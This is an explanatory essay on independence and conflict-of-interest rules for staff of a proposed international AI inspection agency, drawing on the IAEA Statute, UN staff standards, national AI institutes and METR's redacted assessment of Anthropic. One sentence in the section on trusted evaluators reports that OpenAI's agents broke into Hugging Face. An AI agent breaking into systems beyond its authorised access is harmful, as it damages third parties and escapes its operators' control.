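# Staff independence and conflict-of-interest rules for an international AI agency

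## What does it mean for an international agency's staff to be independent?

An international AI agency would check how companies and governments build and use advanced artificial intelligence. None exists yet, but researchers and some governments have proposed that states create one, often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The AI agency's inspectors and testers would handle companies' trade secrets and states' security secrets, and many of them would have learned their work at one of those companies or in one of those governments. Rules on staff independence are meant to ensure that they work only for the agency while they are there.

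The proposals differ widely on what the agency should do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an organisation that would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance, using audits, model evaluations and licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds trial inspections of data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run their models. It treats them as a long-term goal because the IAEA had no model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

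The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to prevent the premature creation of AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, has proposed a far more demanding plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and have officials approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first.

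Governments have so far only asked for an international AI agency. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September, a group of leaders asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Leaders or ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026); the United States and China had not. In November six governments and ten AI companies signed a declaration in Paris that leaves oversight with national authorities and adds independent third-party evaluation (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to agree on a framework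 within a year and to put credible oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Neither the UN's scientific panel on AI nor the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, has the power to inspect. Anyone drafting staff rules for an AI agency therefore has to draw on older inspectorates, regulators in other fields and existing AI evaluators.

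### The basic terms

An international civil servant works for an international organisation and owes loyalty to it, not to any state or firm. In the UN system, the main text on what this involves is the *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*. The International Civil Service Commission, the UN body that oversees conditions of employment, adopted the current version in 2025, according to a document from ITCILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre. The principle is much older. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2017), an oversight body, traced it to the UN Charter, under which staff should have the interest of the United Nations in view as the "sole prevailing interest". The Unit counted the IAEA's staff among those who owe this duty.

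An external instruction is a direction about official duties that comes from a government, company or other body outside the agency. An inspector who lets a data centre's operator decide which servers to examine has taken an external instruction. Obeying the data centre's rule about safety shoes does not count, because the rule does not direct the inspector's official duties. Some cases are less clear. The UN standards require staff to consult their supervisors if they think a host country's instructions threaten their independence.

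Seconded staff are on temporary loan from a government or company and keep a job there to return to. Under the UN standards, they have the same duty of independence as other staff.

A conflict of interest is a private interest or loyalty that could affect, or reasonably appear to affect, an official's judgement. An official can acquire one without doing anything wrong, for example by marrying or by inheriting shares. *Conflict of interest in organizations* (2025), guidance from the international standards body ISO, distinguishes actual, apparent and potential conflicts. A tester who owns shares in an AI company has a potential conflict while her work has nothing to do with the industry's models, and an actual conflict when the agency assigns her that company's model to test. If she has sold the shares but nobody outside the agency knows, an apparent conflict remains.

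The revolving door is the movement of people in both directions between an overseer and those it oversees. Capture is a lasting bias in an agency's work towards the interests of those it oversees or of one powerful member. Staff can come and go for years while the agency's findings stay sound, so the revolving door is not proof of capture, though people often treat it as such. An agency can also be captured without anyone breaking its rules, because capture affects the agency as a whole, whereas a conflict of interest concerns one person and one decision.

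### Four routes of influence

The most obvious way for an outside body to influence staff is to give them instructions. Suppose a defence ministry has lent an inspector to the agency. The night before a visit, her old department head phones and asks her to leave one floor of a data centre for another day, and she does. The UN standards ban this, saying that staff may "neither seek nor receive instructions from any Government, person or entity" outside their organisation. The ban therefore covers instructions from companies as well as governments.

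The ban's counterpart is the member undertaking, in which member states promise not to try to influence the agency's staff. AI companies would not be members, so an AI agency would need to get the same promise from them another way, perhaps through national law or the agreements that give it access to their sites. Breaches of either promise can be hard to detect, because a phone call between old colleagues leaves little trace and both have a reason to keep quiet about it.

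Money and career hopes work without any call. A tester left an AI company two years ago and still holds its shares. The agency asks her to find out whether the company's new model can help someone make a biological weapon. She knows that a bad result would delay the release, and of two possible series of tests she picks the shorter. Nobody has told her to do anything, so a ban on instructions is no help. The rules for this case deal with the interest itself:

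- disclosure, so that the agency knows about the shares;
- recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest;
- divestment, which means selling or giving up the interest;
- a cooling-off period, a time after leaving office during which certain jobs or contacts are barred.

Under the UN standards, staff should also refuse supplementary payments related to an assignment, from governments or anyone else, before, during or after it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends similar rules for private auditors of AI companies: no direct financial stake in the company under audit, public registers of conflicts, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company. It also notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it, so a strict rule would affect a large part of the field.

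*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a small panel to judge whether AI companies have given real answers about who controls their systems. It tests independence by asking only who can remove a member and who pays them. That is a good test for pressure from whoever pays a member now, but it doesn't cover the influence of a job the member hopes to get next year, or influence that involves no reward at all.

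A company can exert this kind of influence by controlling information. For example, it might give an agency's team four days with a new model and a summary of the company's test records that leaves out two failures. The team could then work honestly and still report that it found nothing wrong.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes AI evaluation as a field in which AI companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. It also cites reports of restricted access and very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges. That should widen access, but the paper points to disputes that have already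 arisen over publication.

Information can also go missing without anyone hiding it. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor August (2026) describes an audit of a university chatbot that had opened students' personal records unnecessarily. The engineers fixed the fault but made no official record of it, because no rule required one. August concludes that what outsiders learn about a system's failures generally depends on the goodwill of the people who built it.

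States can steer an agency in the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. A government that chooses which tips to pass on has some influence over where inspectors look.

The rules that can help with this problem are those that give the agency the right to see original records, choose its own samples, take as long as a test needs and publish without the company's consent. Oaths and financial disclosures cannot solve it, because the staff have done nothing wrong.

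The last route is a shared professional outlook. Suppose six testers meet to decide which dangers to test for. Five of them trained at the same two AI companies, where everyone regarded a certain kind of failure as far-fetched. The group drops that failure from the list in a few minutes, even though all six have sold their shares and none wants to go back. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "industry and ideological capture" and argue that once evaluation on the companies' terms becomes normal, it narrows people's idea of what evaluation is for.

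The UN standards warn staff against clinging to the attitudes and ways of working they bring from home, but nobody can check whether staff comply. Rules about who sits on a team are easier to enforce. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a panel with members from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and a sector that uses AI. A protected channel for dissent, which the UN standards call for on controversial matters, also helps. The sixth tester in the example could use it to put her objection on record.

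### Biased judgement and leaked secrets

These routes can lead to two different kinds of failure. A tester may be too lenient with a company, so that the agency's report is wrong, or an inspector may pass secrets to a government even though the report is entirely correct. The usual example of the second is UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998.

Staff may be biased or may leak secrets, and a rule that prevents one of these failures may do nothing about the other, or make it worse. If a tester used to work for company A, the risk of bias is greatest when she tests A's models. Assigning her to the models of its rival, company B, reduces that risk but gives her access to the secrets her former colleagues would most like to have. Similarly, an agency that never sends inspectors to their own country prevents them from going easy on it, but every inspector then works in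 places her own government may want to know about.

Preventing bias and preventing leaks also conflict within a single inspection. The standard protection against bias is to let more people see the work, by adding a second tester or an outside reviewer and by publishing the methods and evidence. But each additional person could leak information. Protecting against leaks means limiting access to those who need it, logging who opens each file, and keeping equipment on site. This secrecy also makes it easier for a biased tester to escape notice.

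Leakage may be the harder failure for an AI agency to prevent. A trained model is a file, so anyone who can copy it has the model. A better training method may be simple enough to remember, and searching people as they leave will not detect it. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises against letting an international agency conduct espionage because this would expose states to new intelligence risks, whereas they already live with the risk of spying by national services.

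Under the UN standards, staff must keep information confidential even after they leave the service, but the same passage does not affect the established practices by which secretariats exchange information with member states. Sharing some information with governments is therefore legitimate, and an agency has to specify exactly which reports go to whom before it can call any other disclosure a leak.

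### Past employers and nationality

Staff can be independent and still have a nationality, political views and a past job at an AI company. Under the UN standards, international civil servants need not give up their "personal political views or national perspectives". They may not represent their countries, or act as a liaison between the organisation and their own government unless the head of the organisation asks them to. Governments and organisations should not put them in a position where their national and international loyalties may conflict. These rules govern how staff and the people around them behave. An agency could not require staff to have no nationality, and banning former employees of AI companies would exclude many of the people best able to notice what a company had left out of its records.

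People with ties to AI companies have helped write the proposals for an agency. Of the eleven people who wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was a contractor for OpenAI. The paper lists these affiliations on its first page, so readers can allow for them. Disclosure is enough for a paper because it binds nobody, but it is not enough for an inspector whose finding can stop a training run.

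A staff member's current ties matter more to her independence than her past. A former employee who has sold her shares and has no job waiting may keep old friendships and habits of thought, but an agency can offset these by pairing her with someone from a different background. A colleague with the same skills and history may still hold shares, receive a salary supplement from his government or have a right to return to his old post. Someone outside the agency can then reward or punish him for what he finds, and putting him on a mixed team does not change that.

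## How far would an AI agency depend on AI companies and security services for its people?

How strict an agency can be about its staff's ties depends on how many capable people without ties it could hire. People commonly assume there are few, because those who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and those who know how to guard secrets and catch cheats work for national security services. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which both evaluate advanced AI models, allow a rough test of this assumption. Their governments announced them, under other names, in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) noted that neither had regulatory powers. They are not inspectorates, but they have had to recruit the kind of people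 an international agency would want.

### The UK institute

The research leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute come largely from AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the institute. It also has more than 100 technical staff with experience in industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, but it does not say how many have worked in each.

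The directors, by contrast, do not appear to have come from AI companies. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had worked in the Prime Minister's private office and on Brexit and COVID policy, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Henry de Zoete, who took over in August 2026, had been a government adviser on AI and had founded a technology start-up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The new chief strategy officer is also a career official. He worked on aid for Ukrainian refugees and on supply chains, then led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams before taking his current post, according to his biography, *Nate Burnikell*. So a testing body can find managers in the civil service, even if it needs former company researchers to design the tests.

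Between Ilott and de Zoete, the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His official biography, *Interim Director*, also mentions crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen the institute's partnerships with intelligence agencies. He stayed for about a year and then, according to UKTN, returned to a previous position at GCHQ.

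A senior intelligence official ran a body to which AI companies show their models before release, and then returned to his agency, as he would have after a secondment, though the published accounts don't call it one. In Britain this is unremarkable because both organisations serve the same government. If an international agency had hired him on those terms, the other member states would have wanted to know what information he took back, and he might have been unable to prove that he took none.

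Leung's position raises a different problem. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. In 2025 she became the Prime Minister's AI adviser while keeping her post at the institute. As adviser she reports directly to the Prime Minister, and her work includes helping the country benefit from AI, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. An international agency could not permit this arrangement, since its staff may not serve a government while they work for it. National institutes can let their staff hold both roles, so an agency that recruits from them will meet candidates who are used to doing both.

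Transformer reported that the British and American governments agreed in 2025 to exchange staff between their AI institutes. A candidate from either institute may therefore have worked for both governments.

### The US centre

CAISSI has had more trouble keeping a director than finding one. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration reorganised it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later renamed it CAISSI.

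Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which had been in a bitter dispute with the administration. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, reported that the White House acted once it realised he had worked there.

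The Commerce Department gave a milder account, saying that it was still completing Burns's hiring formalities when it chose someone else, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

Under normal conflict-of-interest rules, the questions would have been whether Burns still had shares in Anthropic or a promise of a job there, and whether he could step aside when the centre tested Anthropic's models. By the Post's account, the objection was simply to his former employer, with which the government was then in a dispute. In an international agency, a member state could object to an inspector in the same way and call this a concern about independence. Written criteria for disqualifying ties would make that harder.

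Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, came from neither an AI company nor a security service. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

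Meanwhile the centre had stopped publishing. On 26 June Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and its science policy director, Michael Kratsios, about reports that someone had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. The letter also cited a 2 June executive order that gave tasks in this area to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

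Cairncross and Kratsios were already involved in running the centre. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, his "AI czar", to coordinate the government's efforts to keep its lead in AI.

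The fullest account is *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke published by ABC News. Two former officials told Burke that the White House arrangement was informal and that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

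Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is reasonable, because an evaluator that nobody in power listens to achieves little, and the centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. By November, though, the change had brought neither a permanent director nor published results. Reporting to the White House would be less worrying if the centre still published its findings, since outsiders could then compare them with what the government decided. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered a finding when the centre reports informally and publishes nothing.

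### Budgets and pay

The British institute receives £66 million a year, has priority access to part of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and can award over £15 million in research grants. The American centre's budget is $10 million, the same as Araujo and colleagues recorded for 2024/25, when it had around a dozen staff. They also listed C$50 million for Canada's institute and €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office, which has the much wider job of regulating the European AI market. These amounts limit hiring more than any rule on conflicts does. If an expert cost $200,000 a year including overheads, the American budget would pay for fifty people, or twenty at $500,000, with nothing left for computing.

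A UN agency would have little freedom to compete on salary. The UN sets professional pay by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, not private industry, and has long taken that civil service to be the United States'. An AI researcher who moved to such an agency would therefore earn close to a government salary, and might also have to sell shares in a former employer. Some people will accept that, but an agency that cannot fill its posts will be tempted to borrow staff whose old employers still pay them.

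### Access to company data

Even the best staff can assess only what a company lets them see. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included roughly fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

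METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR could not have reached this conclusion as firmly from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included metrics on different stages of training, the benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. He writes that with released models alone, one could argue that capability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise not changed. The internal models' scores ruled out that reading. He also notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR lists among its technical staff, had expected a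 speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These people were well informed, but they needed internal data to change their estimate.

Anthropic also controlled what METR could show to anyone else. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information. It removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

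These terms did leave METR free to disagree with the company. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader of either document knows what METR concluded and that evidence is missing. This is better than a report that omits evidence without saying so, but the reader still cannot check the reasoning.

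A parliamentary committee could not check it either. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the report's redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Mowshowitz, who preferred a redacted report to none, suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

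An agency with treaty inspection rights would not have to accept a company's terms in this way. But it could not share most of what it saw with its member states, because the information could help their companies catch up. Governments would then have to decide whether to believe a finding without seeing the evidence, and their decision would depend largely on whether they trusted the people who had seen it. A government that disliked the finding could attack those people instead of the evidence.

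### Who counts as a trusted evaluator?

An agency could instead recruit from non-profit testers, universities and smaller states. Non-profits can limit their financial ties to AI companies. METR, for example, has not accepted funding from AI companies, cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, and has a policy of disclosing in its reports any conflicts it could not remove. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models and gets money from governments, including a donation from the UK AI Security Institute and a contract with the EU's AI Office.

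This did not protect METR from criticism. In September 2026, some White House officials and AI executives regarded the existing testing groups as too close to the top AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026), published by Axios. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. METR had just investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

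The complaint about the marriage is a legitimate concern for conflict-of-interest rules. METR's spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended, which answers the charge that he held the post while his wife, the investigator, worked on the case. There could still be an appearance of conflict if he was already discussing the post during the investigation, so disclosure rules would need to cover a spouse's negotiations over such posts.

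The complaint about effective altruism is about what people believe, and excluding them for their beliefs is a poor remedy. International civil servants do not have to give up their political views, and an agency that barred one movement would soon face demands to bar others. The complaint has some merit as a warning about a shared outlook, but mixed teams and a channel for dissent would address that better than exclusion.

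The other evaluators under discussion in September also had ties. Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI complained to Axios that many existing evaluations look only at performance. But it is a defence contractor, so relying on it would replace ties to AI companies with ties to a government's security establishment. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which would give each company's secrets to the rivals best able to use them. A White House official thought the companies had the most expertise. AI companies and safety officials pointed out that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

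Universities and smaller states could widen the pool of recruits. Testing bodies already draw on academics, such as Summerfield at Oxford and Raman at Purdue, and by 2024 Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up or designated AI institutes. Araujo and colleagues found too little information about several of these institutes to judge what they could do, so they are more promising as places to train inspectors than as a source of people who are already qualified. The United States and China might both more readily accept staff from countries without a leading AI company, although those countries' governments could still give them instructions.

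The number of experts an agency needs also depends on its task. An agency that counts chips in a data centre needs hardware engineers, who work in many industries. Judging whether a new training method is dangerous requires people who have recently worked with the most advanced models, and most of them will have worked for, or closely with, AI companies. But the agency may not need many. METR's assessment of Anthropic used about half a person-year of work, so twenty assessments of that size would occupy ten or eleven full-time experts. An agency that needs so few could turn down candidates who will not cut their ties, provided it has a right to the data and does not have to keep inspectors at every site all year.

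## What does the IAEA's loyalty oath require, and who can enforce it?

Everyone who joins the IAEA's staff promises to work for the agency alone. The duties behind that promise are in Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the treaty that states accept when they become members, which also contains an undertaking by member states. The oath itself is in the staff regulations, which the agency's Board of Governors adopts and can amend. Anyone who models an AI agency on the IAEA is likely to copy both texts, but their wording differs in a way that leaves it unclear whether the oath covers instructions from a company.

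### Article VII clause by clause

Under Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the Board appoints a Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, where every member has one vote. The Director General hires and manages the staff but is under the Board's control. Each outgoing Board gives ten seats on the next Board to the members most advanced in nuclear technology. If an AI agency reserved board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, the United States and China would help choose and supervise the person who inspects their companies.

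The IAEA must also keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Under its *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975), the Director General can offer fixed-term contracts of up to five years, with no right to renewal, and can take people on secondment. Short contracts would have one advantage for an AI agency, because technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. But an inspector on a short contract has to think about her next job, and whoever decides on renewals has power over her.

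Efficiency, technical competence and integrity are the main criteria for hiring. Subject to those, the Director General must consider wide geographical recruitment and what each member contributes to the agency. The UN Charter has a similar clause on geography but none on contributions. A government that paid a large share of an AI agency's budget could cite a contributions clause when it asked for posts, so a new statute would be better without one.

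Staff must not disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their duties. This ban is subject to their responsibilities to the agency, so an inspector may include a company's secret in a report to her superiors. Under both the regulations and the UN standards, the duty continues after staff leave, and they may never use such information for private advantage. A former tester who takes one company's training method to a job at another breaks the rule, but the agency can no longer dismiss her.

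The same paragraph of Article VII binds both staff and members. Staff may not "seek or receive" external instructions, so an inspector who calls her old ministry for advice on what to inspect breaches the rule as much as one who obeys instructions from it. Members "shall not seek to influence" staff "in the discharge of their duties".

Article VII ends by defining "staff" to include guards. An AI agency should do the same, because a guard who lets someone reach a sealed rack of chips can do as much damage as a dishonest inspector. The agency might also extend the definition to contractors, such as the technicians who maintain its monitoring equipment.

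### From the League of Nations to the UN Charter

The idea of staff who serve no government is about a century old. Hammarskjöld (1961), then the UN's Secretary-General, traced it to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. The earliest plan for the League, by the British official Maurice Hankey, had no international staff. Nine national secretaries, each with assistants from their own country, would have taken turns serving the League's Council.

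Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General of the League of Nations, built a single international staff. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League's Council, wrote in a report that officials, once appointed, were "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens" and for the time being served only the League. The League's staff regulations accordingly banned instructions from "any Government or other authority external to the Secretariat".

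The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, had no such rule. During the 1930s, the conduct of the German and Italian fascists showed how national pressure could weaken the staff's loyalty. The drafters of the UN Charter therefore put the rule into the treaty itself and bound governments as well as officials. Article 100 repeats the League's ban almost word for word and adds the undertaking by member states, which the IAEA's founders later adopted.

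In 1945, at the London commission preparing for the UN, one delegation proposed that each government would have to approve the appointment of its own nationals to the staff. It argued that governments would not trust the staff otherwise, and that officials would be fully independent once appointed. Most states rejected the proposal because it would have given governments an indirect way to press the Secretary-General. States nervous about who will see their data centres would probably make the same case for approving appointments at an AI agency.

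### Does the oath cover a company?

IAEA staff swear or affirm that they will carry out their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience" and act "with the interests of the Agency only in view". They also promise not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from certain outsiders, whom the texts describe in different ways. Two other treaty bodies are useful for comparison: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose treaty the ILO Administrative Tribunal quotes in *Judgment No. 2232*, and the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA).

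| Text | Outsiders covered |
|---|---|
| League staff regulations | "any Government or other authority" |
| UN Charter, Article 100 | "any Government or … any other authority" |
| IAEA Statute, Article VII | "any source external to the Agency" |
| IAEA oath | "any government or other authority external to the Agency" |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | "any Government or … any other source" |
| IRENA staff rules | "any person, entity or authority outside the Agency" |

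A company is plainly a "source", so a tester who lets an AI company choose her tests breaches Article VII of the IAEA Statute. It is less certain that she also breaks the oath's clause on instructions, which refers to a "government or other authority". "Authority" usually means a body with public power, and lawyers often read a general word in light of the specific one before it, so the phrase may cover only governments and similar bodies. The IAEA regulations make this reading more plausible, because their rule on gifts and outside pay uses the broader phrase "any other source external to the Agency", which the drafters did not use in the oath.

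The oath could reasonably be read more widely. A company that will soon re-employ a staff member has authority over her in the everyday sense. The oath also requires her to serve "only" the agency's interests, which rules out serving a company's interests, no matter who gives the orders.

The Statute probably binds staff even if the oath's wording is narrower, because the Board can make regulations only subject to the Statute, so the oath cannot permit what the Statute forbids. But staff speak or sign the oath, and a tester dismissed for taking a company's instructions would point to its exact words. The Director General's version, in the IAEA's *Oath of Office*, still had "Government or other authority" in September 2024.

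An AI agency could settle the matter with one sentence in its oath:

> I will not seek, accept or follow instructions about my official duties from any government, company, or other person or body outside the Agency, including anyone who has employed me or may employ me.

The final clause is there for the former boss who still feels entitled to ask a favour.

The member undertaking needs a matching change. Each member could promise to prohibit companies under its jurisdiction, by law, from trying to influence the agency's staff in their duties. The law would need an exception for objections that a company sends openly to the agency, because companies will sometimes be right that a test was badly designed, and the agency should want to hear about it.

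### Money, future jobs and sympathy

The ban on taking outside instructions does not cover money or career ambitions, and the IAEA regulations address these only in part. Staff need the Director General's approval to accept any gift or pay from outside the agency, and he may give it only in exceptional cases. But the article on staff duties has no rule about shares that staff already own or jobs they take after leaving.

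Like the UN standards, the regulations let staff keep their national sentiments and their political and religious convictions, provided they show reserve and tact. An inspector who acts on those sentiments still breaks her promise to serve only the agency's interests, though she may not realize it.

An oath can also be forgotten. In May 2026, when the UN told its staff to stay out of the campaign to choose the next Secretary-General, a former official recited the UN oath from his time there. He said he was unsure whether the UN still required it, particularly after several former government officials had joined the staff, according to Global Issues' *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026).

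### Hammarskjöld's answer to Khrushchev

Some people think no oath can work because nobody is neutral. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". The Soviet Union was then accusing Hammarskjöld of bias in his handling of the civil conflict in the Congo, where the UN had sent troops. Hammarskjöld replied in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961.

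Hammarskjöld separated two meanings of neutrality. In the first, an official never takes a stand on a political question. Drummond came close to this at the League, where he never addressed the Assembly. The UN's Secretary-General could not do the same, because the Charter lets the Security Council and the General Assembly give him political tasks. But he could be neutral in the second sense, by letting no national interest, group interest or ideology influence how he did them. At a press conference two weeks later, Hammarskjöld granted that there might be no neutral man but claimed that there could be "neutral action by the right kind of man".

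This is a better answer than insisting that officials have no opinions, because outsiders can examine actions. But they need a standard to compare those actions with, and in the Congo they had very little. The Security Council had authorised military help for the Congolese government in a single paragraph. That government then split into rival groups, each claiming to be lawful and each backed by different member states. Whatever Hammarskjöld did would help one side, and no agreed text showed whether he had chosen fairly. He also had a personal stake in the argument, and his legal adviser Oscar Schachter later described the lecture as a defence of Hammarskjöld's own integrity.

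A tester whose only task is to decide whether a model is "dangerous" would be in a similar position. Her job is much easier to defend if the agency has published a list of tests, runs the same ones on every company's models and reports all the results. A company that complains of bias can then point to the test where it thinks she treated it differently. She will still need judgement for new dangers that the list does not cover.

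### Loyalty screening in the 1950s

In 1952 and 1953 American authorities held highly publicised investigations into the loyalty of US citizens on the UN's staff. The charges concerned a small number of people and rested largely on inference, according to Hammarskjöld. The UN could not simply ignore the investigators, because it had no investigating agency of its own and relied on governments for information about the people it hired.

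The Secretary-General agreed to accept information but insisted on making the decision himself. If he dismissed someone merely because a government suspected them, or because of evidence the government would not show him, he would in effect be taking instructions, which Article 100 forbids. Hammarskjöld reported that the United States recognised this principle in the procedures it then set up for hearings and passing information to the UN.

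This rule is good for an AI agency but hard to follow. A government that accuses an inspector of spying will often say that it cannot reveal how it knows. Under the rule, the agency would have to keep her unless it could see the evidence, and the government might then refuse to let her in.

In Peter Duberg's case, the head of an agency gave more weight to a government's screening. Duberg was an American official at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, on a contract that ran until the end of 1954. He refused to answer two US government questionnaires. In early July 1954, UNESCO's Director-General announced that staff whose contracts were expiring would get new ones if they met the standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. A week later, on 13 July, Duberg told him that he would not appear before the US board that examined the loyalty of Americans in international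 organisations. In August the Director-General told Duberg that his conduct was not consistent with the required integrity and that he would not get a new contract. The International Court of Justice's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* (1956) records these facts.

Article VII of the IAEA Statute also makes integrity a condition of employment, in order to secure staff who will resist outside pressure. UNESCO, however, used its integrity requirement to let a staff member go because he had refused to cooperate with a government.

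Duberg went to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff complaints against many international bodies. The tribunal ruled for him in April 1955, and by October it had ruled for three colleagues in similar cases. It ordered compensation. UNESCO's executive board then voted 13 to 5, with 4 abstentions, to challenge the judgments before the International Court of Justice, according to the court's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation* (1956). In October 1956 the court held by 10 votes to 3 that the tribunal had been entitled to hear the cases and that its judgments stood.

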